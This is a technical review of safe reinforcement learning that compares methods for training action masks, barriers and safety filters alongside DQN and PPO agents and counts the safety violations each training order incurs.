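    update the agent on another batch:
        if the episode ended at s':  y = r
        otherwise:  y = r + γ · max of Q_target(s',a') over allowed(s')
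        adjust the Q-network to shrink (Q(s,a) − y)²
```

Compared with Q-learning under a frozen mask, the loop adds a safety label u and an update for the risk network. The label can come from a source such as a collision sensor or a person watching. The program recomputes allowed(s') for every batch because the mask keeps changing. Using separate batches for the two networks lets the designer train the risk network on more unsafe transitions without changing the Q-network's training data.

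### An untrained mask and a moving target

An untrained risk network outputs a risk estimate for every action, so its initial estimates determine which actions the agent may take. If they are around 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1, the mask blocks every action and the agent can only take its fallback action. If they are near zero, the mask allows every action, and the agent has to fail before the mask can learn which ones to block. Most of the methods below start by allowing every action.

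Once the mask starts learning, it changes the values that the Q-network has to learn. In the bridge example, suppose the mask allows the jump at first, so Q(A, bridge) rises to 18. After some falls, the mask blocks the jump, and the correct value of the bridge drops to 9, although neither the environment nor the rewards have changed. Until the Q-network learns the new value, the agent keeps choosing the bridge over the detour.

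The problem is worse if the jump's estimated risk hovers around the threshold. The target for the bridge then alternates between 18 and 9, and the estimate settles between the two. If the mask allows the jump in more than a third of the updates, the average exceeds 12 and the bridge looks better than the detour. In an ordinary DQN, a small change in the weights usually moves the target only slightly. With a learned mask, the same small change can allow or block the jump, which moves the target between 9 and 18. Updating the mask only at intervals gives the Q-network time to adjust between updates.

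A mask that works well makes unsafe examples rare in the training data, so the risk network can forget them, as Lipton and colleagues' DQN did. Keeping unsafe transitions in a separate buffer that is never overwritten avoids this.

### False blocks that confirm themselves

Suppose the mask correctly blocks the ice and the jump, but a few bad updates push the detour's estimated risk above the threshold, so the mask blocks it too. The agent again has to cross the bridge, which returns 9 instead of 12. From then on, new episodes add only crossings to the buffer. Older detour transitions could still correct the estimate until the buffer overwrites them. After that, the estimate changes only if updates for other actions happen to shift shared weights. The mistake doesn't show up in the Q-values, which are accurate for the remaining actions, or in the log, which shows no violations.

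A false allow usually doesn't last as long as a false block, because the agent eventually takes the action and falls, which gives the risk network the example it was missing. Joint training therefore tends to correct false allows and keep false blocks, so the mask can gradually block more safe actions. For example, if each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly blocking a particular safe action, and blocks are permanent, the action has a 37% chance of still being allowed after 1,000 updates (0.999 to the power of 1,000).

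One way to correct false blocks is to let the agent occasionally retry blocked actions, but it can't tell which blocks are false, so it also retries actions that were blocked correctly. An agent that ignores the mask and takes the blocked action on 1% of its visits to P falls on 1% of those visits for as long as it keeps doing so. Other methods try to prevent false blocks by requiring stronger evidence before blocking an action.

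### Blocking only after observed harm

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, block an action only when the agent's experience shows that it can lead to harm. (This paper predates their work on the binary Bellman operator.) They keep a table B(s,a), called a barrier, which is 0 for an allowed action and minus infinity for a blocked one. All entries start at 0. After each transition, the update is

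B(s,a) ← B(s,a) + log(1 − d) + max B(s',a'),

where d is 1 if the transition caused damage and 0 otherwise. The logarithm is 0 for a harmless transition and minus infinity for a harmful one. An entry therefore falls to minus infinity if the action caused damage, or if it led to a state where every action is already blocked. No later update can raise it again.

In the bridge example, the mask blocks jumping after the agent's first jump. The agent's first trip over the ice doesn't change the mask at A, because both actions at B still look safe. Suppose the agent goes left at B and falls, which blocks left, then goes right on its next trip and falls again. The update can block the ice only after both of these falls, and it needs another transition from A to B to do so. A replay buffer can supply an old one. Without a buffer, the agent has to step onto the ice a third time and fall again. Learning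 the correct mask takes at least three falls.

This rule treats an action as unsafe if it leaves any chance of damage that later choices can't remove. With a table and labels that are always correct, it never blocks an action that is safe by that standard. The standard is strict enough that if the detour had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall, the rule would permanently block it after one fall.

For designers who accept some risk, Castellano and colleagues analyse a simpler problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines that cause damage at different unknown rates. After each pull, a statistical test compares the evidence that the machine's damage rate is above the limit with the evidence that it is comfortably below it. The agent discards the machine only when the evidence against it is strong enough. The designer can limit the chance of discarding a safe machine to any level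 α, but with a lower α the agent pulls unsafe machines more times, and so causes more damage, before the test rejects them.

Their main theoretical result, the separation principle, explains why safety and reward can have separate learners. Suppose the value of a policy is its expected discounted reward plus the sum of all its log(1 − d) terms. The principle states that, for any policy,

total value of (s,a) = reward value of (s,a) + barrier value of (s,a).

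The proof has two cases. If the policy can't cause damage, every logarithm is 0, so the total is just the reward value. If it can, the barrier value is minus infinity, which bounded rewards can't offset. In both cases, the total equals the reward value plus the barrier value. An agent can therefore learn the barrier without knowing the rewards, and the barrier stays valid if the task changes. The principle depends on ruling out any risk of damage, so it doesn't carry over to a mask that tolerates a 5% risk.

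At each step, the joint algorithm draws a random state-action pair that isn't blocked, observes the outcome and updates the barrier. It then makes an ordinary Q-learning update and adds the barrier to the Q-value. This gives a blocked action a Q-value of minus infinity, which in effect masks the target. Castellano and colleagues prove that the Q-values converge to the correct values and that the expected time to find all the unsafe pairs is finite. The proof assumes a finite table and the ability to start each step from any state, which usually requires a simulator.

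Their navigation experiment, however, trained the barrier first, for two million episodes. A simulated robot moved through a square room with an obstacle in the middle, and touching the obstacle or an outer wall counted as damage. Discretizing its position, heading and steering gave 28,224 state-action pairs. Two Q-learning agents then learned to reach a goal, one restricted by the barrier and one without it. After 20,000 episodes, and again after 50,000, the restricted agent reached the goal safely in all 100 test runs, while the other agent did so in 49.

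The experiment shows that a finished barrier helps, but it doesn't test joint training. The comparison also leaves out the two million episodes the barrier needed. The restricted agent stayed further from the obstacle than the other agent, perhaps because each table entry covers many exact positions, and a collision from any one of them blocks the action for all.

### Blocking only with enough confidence

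A neural network can't keep a permanent record for every state, but it can estimate the uncertainty of its predictions. Zahavy and colleagues used this idea in *Learn What Not to Learn* (2018), which adds an action elimination network to a DQN. The network removes useless actions, such as commands that a text game rejects, rather than dangerous ones. After each action, the environment returns an elimination signal e, and the network learns to predict e by minimising the squared error.

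Let E(s,a) be the predicted signal and φ(s) the activations of the network's last hidden layer, which act as a summary of the state. For each action, the program also maintains a matrix V_a built from the summaries of the states where the agent has tried that action. The agent may choose a if

E(s,a) − √( β φ(s)ᵀ V_a⁻¹ φ(s) ) < ℓ.

The square root is a margin of uncertainty that shrinks as the agent tries a more often in similar states. The constant β scales this margin. The network blocks an action only if even the low end of its estimate reaches the threshold ℓ. The greedy choice, the random choice and the maximum in the Q-learning target all use only the allowed actions.

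In a simple case, it takes seven tries for the network to block an action. Suppose the state summary is a single number that is always 1, β is 1, ℓ is 0.5, and V_a is 1 plus the number of tries, n. If every try returns e = 1, a standard regularised estimate is n/(n + 1), and the margin is 1/√(n + 1). After six tries, the low end is 0.857 − 0.378 = 0.479, which is below ℓ, so the agent may still choose the action. After seven, the low end is 0.521, and the network blocks the action.

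Typing a rejected command seven times does little harm, but falling seven times might destroy a robot. A safety mask could instead allow an action only if the estimate plus the margin is below ℓ. In the same example, the mask would then allow a harmless action only after four tries, but it would never let the agent make the first, so it would need safe examples from another source to start with.

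Seurin and colleagues trace the idea of eliminating actions to Even-Dar and colleagues (2006), who discarded an action as soon as its value fell outside a confidence interval. Seurin and colleagues contrast the elimination network with their own extra loss, which does not change the set of actions.

### Two Q-networks for air traffic

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a mask and a DQN together on a larger problem in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility* (2022). Their SafeDQN steers one aircraft to a destination through airspace where others fly along fixed routes. The simulation is two-dimensional, and the agent chooses among nine combinations of speed and heading changes. It receives a reward of 1 for arriving and penalties of 0.0001 per step, 0.5 for a conflict (coming too close to another aircraft) and 1 for a collision.

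SafeDQN splits this reward between two networks. The goal network learns from the arrival reward and the step penalty, and the safety network learns from conflicts and collisions. The agent adds the two networks' values for each action and considers the action with the highest total. If that action's safety value is below a threshold, the agent discards it and tries the next best. Both networks learn from the same replay buffer throughout the run.

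A fixed threshold is hard to choose because the safety values keep changing during training. Wang and colleagues therefore set the threshold in each state to the average safety value of the nine actions. At least one action always reaches the average, so the agent never needs a fallback.

But the average doesn't measure how dangerous the actions are. If all nine are harmless and their safety values differ only through estimation error, the mask still blocks every action below the average. In a dead end, it allows the actions that look least bad. One terrible action can also lower the average enough for the mask to allow a moderately bad one. With safety values of 0, −0.2 and −1, the average is −0.4, so the mask allows the action worth −0.2.

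A fixed threshold on the safety values would probably have been unreliable. In one example from the paper, the safety network assigned 0.1352 to a safe state and −0.0013 to a dangerous one. The safety rewards are never positive, so the value for the safe state should have been at most zero. The network ranked the two states correctly, but its values can't be read as amounts of risk.

During training, random exploration bypasses the mask. After applying the mask, the program replaces the chosen action with a random one, with a probability that shrinks over the run. The agent can then retry actions that the mask wrongly blocked, but it can also fly into other aircraft. The Q-learning target, as Wang and colleagues write it, doesn't include the mask either.

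The agents trained for 20,000 episodes and were then tested on the same 500 random cases with ten routes. One pair received data on every aircraft, while the other received data only on the three nearest and had trained with varying numbers of routes.

| Agent | Aircraft it observes | Collisions | Conflict rate | Ran out of time | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | all | 15.0% | 5.52% | 0.0% | 203 |
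| SafeDQN | all | 11.8% | 1.71% | 3.8% | 325 |
| DQN | three nearest | 11.8% | 3.69% | 0.0% | 217 |
| SafeDQN | three nearest | 2.0% | 1.02% | 1.8% | 316 |

With the three nearest aircraft as input, SafeDQN collided in about 10 of the 500 cases and the plain DQN in about 59. SafeDQN took roughly 100 more steps to arrive, for which the reward penalty is only 0.01. Its advantage in avoiding conflicts shrank when there were more than 20 routes.

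These tests were run after training, so they don't show how many collisions occurred while the mask was learning. SafeDQN differs from the plain DQN in both the split reward and the threshold, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The input also mattered a great deal, since without the chosen input the SafeDQN agent collided as often as the plain DQN that observed only the nearest aircraft.

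An attacker could also exploit the separate safety network. Wang and colleagues used it to compute small changes to the agent's inputs. Making these changes on a well-chosen quarter of the steps raised the collision rate as much as making them on every step.

### Sharing evidence between actions

A false block lasts because data about other actions may not show whether the blocked one is safe. Those data can help correct the error if the mask infers facts about the state and derives every action's safety from them. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) describes such a mask for puzzles with strict rules. Its agent uses PPO rather than a Q-network, and a violation is an illegal move, not physical harm.

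In one of their tasks, the agent fills in a small Sudoku grid that it sees only as an image of handwritten digits. A person supplies three things in advance:

- a list of possible facts, such as "the top left square contains a 1";
- the constraints on which facts can be true together, such as that a square can't contain two numbers;
- the precondition for each action, such as that the number isn't already in the same row or column.

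A neural network takes the image and assigns a probability to each complete description of the grid. By design, any description that breaks the constraints gets zero probability. The mask uses the most likely description and blocks every action whose precondition is false in it. The mask only has to learn how to read the grid, because the rules are built in.

The training labels record only whether each move broke a rule, not which digits are in the grid. The program uses the predicted descriptions to compute the probability that the move was legal, and a cross-entropy loss compares this probability with the label. The network trains every 1,000 steps, with 1,000 gradient updates each time, and the mask stays fixed in between. The PPO agent updates after each episode.

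The mask can learn about several illegal moves from one example. When Han and colleagues trained their method on a single forbidden move, it lowered the probability of four related actions. A method that learned from penalties lowered only the probability of the move itself. By the same reasoning, the mask should be easier to correct when it blocks a legal move. If it does so because it misreads a 7 as a 1, the results of other moves in that row can correct the reading without the agent ever trying the blocked move, though Han and colleagues don't test this directly. When they replaced the constrained model of descriptions with an ordinary network, training became very unstable.

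They report that the violation rate was slightly higher early in training, before the mask had learned to recognise the state, and then fell rapidly to near zero. Throughout training, it stayed below the rates of plain PPO and a PPO variant with safety costs. Across 16 Sudoku, queens-placement and graph-colouring tasks, the final rate ranged from 0.1% to 6.1% of episodes. Rainbow, an improved DQN without a mask, broke a rule in at least 88% of episodes on 14 of these tasks. The rate for PLPG, another method with a learned mask, ranged from 5.9% to 98.2%.

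Much of this success depends on rules written by a person, and few robots come with such a complete list. The preconditions also check only one step ahead, so the mask allows a legal number even if it makes the grid impossible to complete. The agent has to learn from reward to avoid such dead ends. In principle the same mask would work with a DQN, whose target would also need to be masked. PPO doesn't take a maximum over next actions, so it avoids the jumps in the target that a changing mask causes in a DQN.

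### A filter that stays off during training

If the mask doesn't block actions during training, the agent can still try actions the mask wrongly considers unsafe, and the mask can learn from the results. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) trains a task agent and a safety agent at the same time, but the safety agent starts checking the task agent's proposed actions only after training. If an action's safety value is at or below a threshold, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest safety value.

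Both agents learn from the same episodes but keep separate replay buffers. Once the system enters an unsafe state, a gate blocks new transitions from the safety agent's buffer, while the task agent keeps collecting them until the episode ends. The safety agent can therefore treat the first violation as the end of the episode. An extra loss trains it to assign low values to unsafe states.

The safety agent has a reward of its own. In safe places it earns up to 1 per step, and more the further it is from danger. If it enters an unsafe state at step t, it receives

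−1 / ( γᵗ (1 − γ) ).

The penalty grows with the time step t to cancel the discount. Suppose an episode starts in a dead end, the agent earns 0.5 on each of the 50 steps before the fall, and γ is 0.9. The rewards add up to about 5 after discounting. A fixed penalty of 10 would be discounted to about 0.05, so the dead end would have a value of about 4.9 and look safe. The growing penalty is about 1,940 at step 50, which is discounted to 10 and gives the dead end a value of about −5.

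Sue and colleagues prove that, if the values are exact, every dead end has a value below zero and every state where the agent can stay safe has a value above zero. A filter with a threshold of 0 then never lets the system leave the safe set. The proof assumes an environment without randomness and episodes of limited length, since otherwise the penalty would grow without bound.

The test used a simulated car that had to reach a goal with a forbidden circle in the way. The agents used SAC, not Q-networks. The task agent alone averaged a return of 46.4 but finished only 1.7% of episodes without a violation. With the filter, it had no violations in ten runs of 100 episodes, but its return dropped to 7.1. An agent trained with a large penalty for violations also had none and averaged a return of −2.1. The filter's threshold, chosen by trying different settings, was 67.38, far from the theoretical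 value of 0.

The same filter also worked on agents it hadn't trained with. Three of four such agents, including one that acted at random, had no violations, and the fourth was safe in 98.8% of episodes.

Some of the lost return is unavoidable because the shortest route to the goal was forbidden. But the task agent also learned its values without the filter, so it may plan routes that the filter will interrupt, as an agent with an unmasked target does. Sue and colleagues warn that strong conflicts between task and safety can leave the system stuck.

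Their hardware test did use a DQN as the safety agent, which had to keep a soft silicone limb within 30 degrees of vertical. The limb bends when an electric current heats one of its four metal coils. The DQN trained in a simulator built from recorded movements, whose predictions were off by about 15 degrees. On the real limb, the filter then supervised a fixed 33-second sequence of commands that would otherwise have made the limb trace a diamond. The limb stayed within the limit, but only with a threshold of 90, which made the filter very conservative. This shows that a DQN safety filter can work on hardware even when it was trained in an inaccurate simulator. The experiment didn't test joint training, since no task agent was learning.

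### Penalties and caps in place of a mask

A danger model trained beside a DQN doesn't have to block anything. In their 2016 work on intrinsic fear, Lipton and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether a state lies within a few steps of a catastrophe, and subtract its output from the Q-learning target:

y = r + γ max Q(s',a') − λ F(s').

Here F(s') is the predicted probability of danger, and λ is its weight. A separate buffer holds the dangerous examples so that the classifier does not forget them.

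Intrinsic fear behaves differently from a mask when the classifier is wrong. Suppose λ is 12 and the classifier mistakenly gives the safe end of the detour a danger of 0.6. The detour's value drops from 12 to 4.8, so the agent prefers to take the bridge and cross, which is worth 9. But the detour is still available. With an exploration rate of 0.1 and three actions at A, the agent takes it at random on 1 visit in 30. Each trip gives the classifier another safe example, so intrinsic fear can correct the equivalent of a false block. The same random steps also take the agent onto the ice, however certain the classifier is that B is dangerous, so intrinsic fear can't rule out a violation.

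In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the safety critic sets a cap on each action's value. Leaving out the discounting terms and the hostile disturbance, the joint value is

Q(s,a) = min { r + expected value of max Q(s',a'), S(s,a) }.

S(s,a) is a safety value, roughly K times the smallest safety margin the agent will have if it takes a and then follows its current policy. Suppose S is −50 for any action that leads to a fall and 50 for any other action. The jump then has a value of −50 despite its reward of 20, while crossing keeps its ordinary value of 10.

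The bridge example shows why the two values need to learn at different speeds. While the agent still jumps at P, S(A, bridge) is −50. A tiny change in the Q-values can make the agent cross instead, which raises S(A, bridge) to 50. If both values learned at the same rate, the joint value would keep updating toward the safety of a policy the agent no longer followed. The method therefore updates the safety critic faster, so that it can settle before the joint value changes much.

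The convergence proof covers tabular learning and requires the ratio of the slow learning rate to the fast one to shrink towards zero. Under further assumptions, including a large enough K and learning that gets close enough to a safe set of values, the joint values converge to those of the best safe policy.

K has to be large because a low cap also reduces the values of safe actions. A test on a simulated object that accelerates left and right shows how large K must be. The test used exact calculations over 60,379 states to measure how much return each method lost compared with the best safe policy. None of the methods produced a violation.

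| Method | Average loss | Largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values computed over safe actions only | 0 | 0 |
| Values computed without the mask, then masked | 0.301 | 0.507 |
| The same values, with a filter that substitutes the safest action | 0.452 | 0.820 |
| Joint value, K = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint value, K = 10,000 | 0.541 | 3.039 |
| Joint value, K = 1,000 | 5.615 | 11.204 |

The top row has the same solution as Q-learning with a masked target and a perfect mask. The next row uses the same mask but leaves it out of the target, so its loss directly measures the effect of that mistake. The third row uses the same kind of filter as Sue and colleagues. The joint value matches the masked target only at the largest K, and at half that K it does worse than masking the wrong values. With a perfect mask, the joint value has no advantage over a masked target. It is meant for cases where the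 safe actions aren't known in advance.

For larger problems, the method uses neural networks and soft actor-critic (SAC) instead of Q-learning over a short list of actions. The joint critic's learning rate is half the safety critic's, whereas the proof assumes that this ratio approaches zero. On 11 simulated locomotion tasks, with an adversary pushing the robot, the trained agents averaged at most 0.03 violations per episode. A separate task agent with an added safety filter averaged up to 0.35 violations per episode and earned less reward on 10 of the 11 tasks.

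Those counts come from test episodes after training. The theory gives no guarantee about violations during training. Such a guarantee would require a safe starting point and a safe way to explore, and the method assumes neither.

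## How many violations each training order costs

A two-stage agent can learn its task without any violations, but training its mask may already have caused hundreds. A fair comparison of the two training orders has to count the violations from both stages. Papers often leave out those from the first stage, as Westley and Rens did with ViGIS.

### The count in the bridge example

Suppose a first-stage agent explores the bridge example at random. In a third of its episodes it steps onto the ice and falls. In another third it takes the bridge, and half of those episodes end in a jump. Altogether it falls in half its episodes, or about 10 times in 20 episodes.

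Jumping at P, going left at B and going right at B all lead straight to a fall. Each of these three choices occurs in one episode in six, so the chance that a particular one never occurs in 20 episodes is (5/6)²⁰, or 2.6%. The chance that at least one of the three never occurs is about 8%.

Such a gap can cause more falls than the whole first stage. Suppose the frozen mask allows any choice it has no example against, and the agent then runs for 1,000 episodes with an exploration rate of 0.1. If the mask has no example of left, or none of right, it allows the ice, and the agent steps onto it at random in about 33 episodes. If it has no example of the jump, the agent falls about 900 times. Weighted by probability, these gaps add an average of about 25 falls. Doubling the first stage to 40 episodes adds 10 falls but reduces that average to below 1.

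A joint learner that has a replay buffer and blocks a choice after one fall needs at most three falls, one for each fatal choice. But these falls happen on the real task, where a fall may do more damage than in a supervised first stage. If a fall on the real task is more than 3.3 times as bad as a supervised one, the 10 supervised falls do less total harm, even for a single task.

The comparison also depends on how many tasks use the mask. A joint learner that starts afresh on each task falls up to three times per task. A two-stage learner falls about 10 times while learning the mask, which the designer can then reuse for as long as the same states count as unsafe. If the joint learner falls three times on every task, the two-stage mask results in fewer total falls from the fourth task on.

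| Method | 1 task | 3 tasks | 4 tasks | 10 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-stage, random first stage | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Joint, new mask for each task | 3 | 9 | 12 | 30 |
| Joint, same mask kept throughout | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two-stage, first stage in a simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The joint rows give the most falls possible. The two-stage rows assume that the first stage found all three fatal choices.)

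At most three of the random agent's ten falls add anything new to the mask. If the first stage blocked each fatal choice after one fall, it too would need at most three falls, and the order of training would only affect where they happened. Designers usually don't know how many choices are fatal, but one who knew there were exactly three could also stop once the log contained all of them, which takes 11 episodes and 5.5 falls on average.

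### Simulators, logs and masks kept from earlier tasks

Running the first stage in a simulator removes its falls from the count, and the effect can be large. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares several agents trained inside a learned simulator with one trained in the real environment. The simulator-trained agents visited no real unsafe states during training, while the other agent spent roughly 50,000 steps on grass, which counted as unsafe, before it reached its best return. This count covers only the agents' own training, so any violations caused by collecting data for the learned simulator also belong in the total.

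Zhang and colleagues list violations during training separately from violations in testing, and they record 0 training violations for an agent that learned entirely from logged data. That is reasonable when the log would exist anyway, as hospital records do. If the designer makes a robot crash to fill the log, those crashes are first-stage violations.

Keeping a joint mask between tasks removes the main advantage of the two-stage mask, as the third row of the table shows. Shperberg, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Rule-based Shield*, point out that an action's usefulness depends on the task, while knowledge about its safety can carry over to a new task. Castellano and colleagues make the same point about their barrier in their separation principle. Joint training allows the designer to keep the mask, so the fourth-task rule applies only to joint learners that relearn it for each task.

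### One violation for each mistake

The agent in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) permanently blocks an action after one catastrophe, as Castellano and colleagues' barrier does. It keeps a table of the catastrophic state-action pairs it has met and blocks them from then on, so the number of catastrophic mistakes can't exceed the number of catastrophic pairs.

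The method needs a discrete environment and a list of mistakes short enough to store. It also assumes that the agent finds out straight away whether its last action was catastrophic, even if the harm comes later. In the bridge example, the agent would be told that the first step onto the ice was the mistake, and it would need two falls instead of three. Shperberg and colleagues call this assumption strong. They suggest that a program could run a simulator backwards from an accident to find the action that made it unavoidable, or that experts could investigate, as they do after plane crashes.

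Shperberg and colleagues ran their tests in LavaGrid, a maze in which lava occasionally covers some tiles. About 94% of episodes have no lava, but there are some 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements of it. The agent can't see the lava and receives only a code for its arrangement, so it learns nothing about one arrangement from a mistake in another. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and stepping into lava loses 1,000. They added their table to a PPO agent and compared it with plain PPO and several methods designed for safety, averaging five runs of each.

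The agent with the table quickly found the best policy, and no other method did so reliably. It never repeated a mistake, whereas every other method repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. Plain PPO mostly learned to stand still, probably because of repeated 1,000-point penalties. Two versions of a risk-averse method made even fewer mistakes than the agent with the table, but they hardly ever moved, so violation counts are not very informative without the rewards.

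The table is also easy to share. Ten agents learning at once reached the best policy about ten times faster with a common table than with individual tables, and made fewer mistakes in total. In the bridge example, sharing a mask would cut the falls among ten joint learners from as many as 30 to three, provided each fall updated the mask before another agent reached the same choice. The mask also carried over between goals. When the goal could be in any of three corners, the agent with the table learned to reach all of them after 30,000 steps on average, while agents using the other methods all settled on not moving.

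An agent that never repeats a mistake can still make many, because with 2 × 10²⁵ arrangements it can keep making new ones. The mistake rate in LavaGrid fell because the common arrangements came up early. A table is also of little use in a continuous environment, where the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. A network can generalise to mistakes the agent hasn't made, but it may also let the agent repeat old ones. Shperberg and colleagues propose using a table for known mistakes and a network for similar ones, but they didn't test the combination.

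### How far generalisation can reduce the count

If similar actions share measurable features, one mistake can rule out many others. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) work out how many mistakes an agent then needs to make to learn the mask. They are motivated by the computation required to check actions rather than by safety. In structural engineering, for example, checking whether a design change is permissible can take extensive simulation, so nobody can compute the whole mask in advance. The same mathematics applies when the invalid actions are unsafe ones.

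A masked decision process is an ordinary decision problem with a mask added. If the agent takes an invalid action, it moves to a "cemetery" state, where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. The agent knows a list of d numbers, φ(s,a), that describes each state-action pair. It doesn't know the d weights u that turn this description into a score:

score(s,a) = φ(s,a) · u, and m(s,a) = 1 if the score is positive.

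The agent observes the score without noise after every action, valid or not. The true mask fits the linear formula perfectly.

Suppose a robot's actions differ only in speed and slope, and φ = (1, speed, slope), so that d = 3. The robot tries three actions:

| Speed | Slope | Score | Valid? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | yes |

The three equations give weights of 1.5, −1 and −0.4, which fully determine the mask. The robot can now calculate, for instance, that a speed of 1.5 on a slope of 1 scores −0.4, without trying it. Learning the weights took one violation, which was avoidable because a speed of 0.5 on level ground would have been safe and equally informative.

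The general bound follows from the same reasoning. An algorithm is reasonable if it never takes an action it could already have ruled out. Each of its mistakes then adds an equation that didn't follow from the earlier ones, and d independent equations determine all the weights, so it can make at most d mistakes, however many states and actions there are. In a plain table, every state-action pair is its own feature, so d equals the number of pairs and nothing generalises, as in LavaGrid.

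Reboul and colleagues express their main results as regret, the reward an agent loses because it doesn't follow the best policy from the start. An episode has H steps worth at most 1 each, so a mistake costs at most H. Their first algorithm, version-space optimism, keeps every set of weights that fits the scores so far and follows the policy that would earn most under the most favourable of them. In each episode it either plays as well as possible or learns something new about the mask. After T episodes, its regret is at most

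H × min{T, d}.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Reboul and colleagues prove that for every d of at least 2 there is an environment where any algorithm's regret can reach at least

(H/4) × min{T, d − 1}.

The proof uses a room with d − 1 doors, only one of which is valid. Every wrong door gives the same score, so a failure rules out only that door. With ten doors, the agent fails 4.5 times on average before it finds the right one. Training the mask first wouldn't help, because the first-stage agent would have to try the same doors. Using a simulator or a log only changes where those failures happen.

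Joint training has to learn the mask while the agent is still learning how the environment works, and the two kinds of error might make each other worse. A separation theorem gives conditions under which they don't. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most

(regret from learning the environment) + H × [ min{T, d} + √( (T/2) ln(2/δ) ) ].

The bound adds a second term for learning the mask to the term for learning the environment, instead of multiplying the two. The square root can be the larger part of this second term. With T = 10,000, d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 136, while the mask's dimensions contribute 10. The square root comes from a statistical step in the proof, not from extra violations. The same proof shows that at most d episodes contain an invalid action, even while the agent is learning everything else.

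The theorem requires an algorithm that is optimistic about the mask and the environment together. It also requires a bound on learning the environment, which a DQN doesn't have. The bound must also hold for data that the agent collects while its mask is incomplete, and Reboul and colleagues warn that a bound proved for an unmasked environment doesn't establish this. One way to meet the condition is to discard the data from failed episodes.

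### Where optimism explores badly

The worst case does not show the large differences between algorithms in easier environments. For example, suppose a room has 21 doors and each episode lasts 20 steps. The best door gives 20 points. Two others open onto a long corridor, which gives nothing at first and then one point per step. The other 18 are invalid. At the end of the corridor, the agent can test any of the original doors again. If it tests a wrong one there, it still ends with 18 points, so it loses 2 points instead of 20.

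The optimistic algorithm never uses the corridor after finding it. Any untried door might yield 20 and the corridor yields at most 19, so the algorithm keeps trying doors at the start. On average it opens nine invalid doors and loses about 180 points.

Reboul and colleagues' second algorithm, λ-planning, moves using only actions known to be valid and receives a bonus λ for reaching one whose validity is unknown. It sets λ to the lowest value at which exploring appears at least as good as the best return that any remaining mask would allow. This lets it collect the corridor's points on the way to a test.

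The corridor is less useful for safety than for limiting lost reward. The doors at its end have the same features as the doors at the start, so an invalid door is invalid in both places. λ-planning loses less reward per mistake, but each test of an invalid door is still a violation, and one that injures the agent is about as serious on the last step as on the first.

Reboul and colleagues also tested carrying a mask from one task to the next. They used random environments with 10 states and 5 actions, and made each new mask differ only slightly from the last. Both algorithms lost much less reward when they started from the earlier mask, and the benefit shrank as the difference between the masks grew. Even a partly learned mask helped. This supports keeping a joint mask between tasks, at least in problems that fit the linear formula.

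A deep Q-learning agent has much less information to learn from. It has to learn its features, a fall usually gives it a yes-or-no label instead of an exact score, and a dead end delays even that label. In the robot example, yes-or-no labels would leave many possible weights after three attempts. The bound of d mistakes is therefore a best case for learned masks, which have needed far more examples in practice.

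### Refitting the mask during the run

Some methods divide joint training into short phases. Dey, Dasgupta and Dey (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization*, repeat this cycle:

1. The agent collects experience under the current mask, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) that predicts whether the next state will be unsafe. If the mask blocks a proposal, the agent proposes again. After a fixed number of blocked proposals, it takes its first choice anyway.
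2. The program refits the mask every 50 to 200 episodes.
3. PPO updates the main policy for reward.
4. A second policy also trains on the blocked proposals, each recorded with a penalty. The program then pulls the main policy towards it in the states where something went wrong.

The last step addresses a weakness of masking. An agent that relies on its mask may never learn to avoid danger by itself, so it would be unsafe without the mask. Dey and colleagues compared their method with plain PPO, which received the same penalties for violations. Each violation ended the episode.

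| Task | PPO: failed / total episodes | Phased method: failed / total episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-Pole | 813 / 1,510 (54%) | 715 / 1,408 (51%) |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,807 / 2,120 (85%) | 1,505 / 1,823 (83%) |
| Lunar lander, discrete | 552 / 1,108 (50%) | 421 / 1,144 (37%) |
| Lunar lander, continuous | 591 / 1,417 (42%) | 263 / 1,099 (24%) |

The phased method had fewer violations on every task, but hundreds remained, and on the first two tasks the failure rate barely changed. The mask started with no data and predicted only one step ahead, so it couldn't detect when a pole was already certain to fall. On Cart-Pole and the continuous lander, Dey and colleagues set the threshold to 1.00, so the mask could block an action only when the forest's prediction was completely certain, if at all. Much of the improvement on the lander may therefore have come from the policy updates.

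*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a better result for joint training. Its method estimates a model of the environment during the run and periodically recomputes the shield from it. In most environments, the agent had about as many violations as one with an oracle shield, the ideal case. The largest change came at the first update, after 1,000 episodes. Unlike most joint methods, this one begins by treating nearly every action as unsafe and relying on a fallback rule. This avoids some of the early falls, but the agent earns less reward until its policy adapts to the updated shield.

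### Moving gradually from stored data to new experience

A schedule can also start with logged data and gradually add new experience. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for the agent's own learning on Atari games. Early batches come mostly from logged data, and the share of new experience rises until it reaches half. A separate safety component replaces forbidden actions with the nearest permitted ones.

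A fixed rule supplied from outside determines which actions are forbidden, so no mask is trained. The study therefore provides evidence about the schedule and the learning target, but not about how many violations occur while learning a mask. In the game Seaquest, the agent typically went 9,634 steps before its first violation, compared with 4,156 for an agent that used a classifier as its shield. Part of that difference comes from having the rule supplied.

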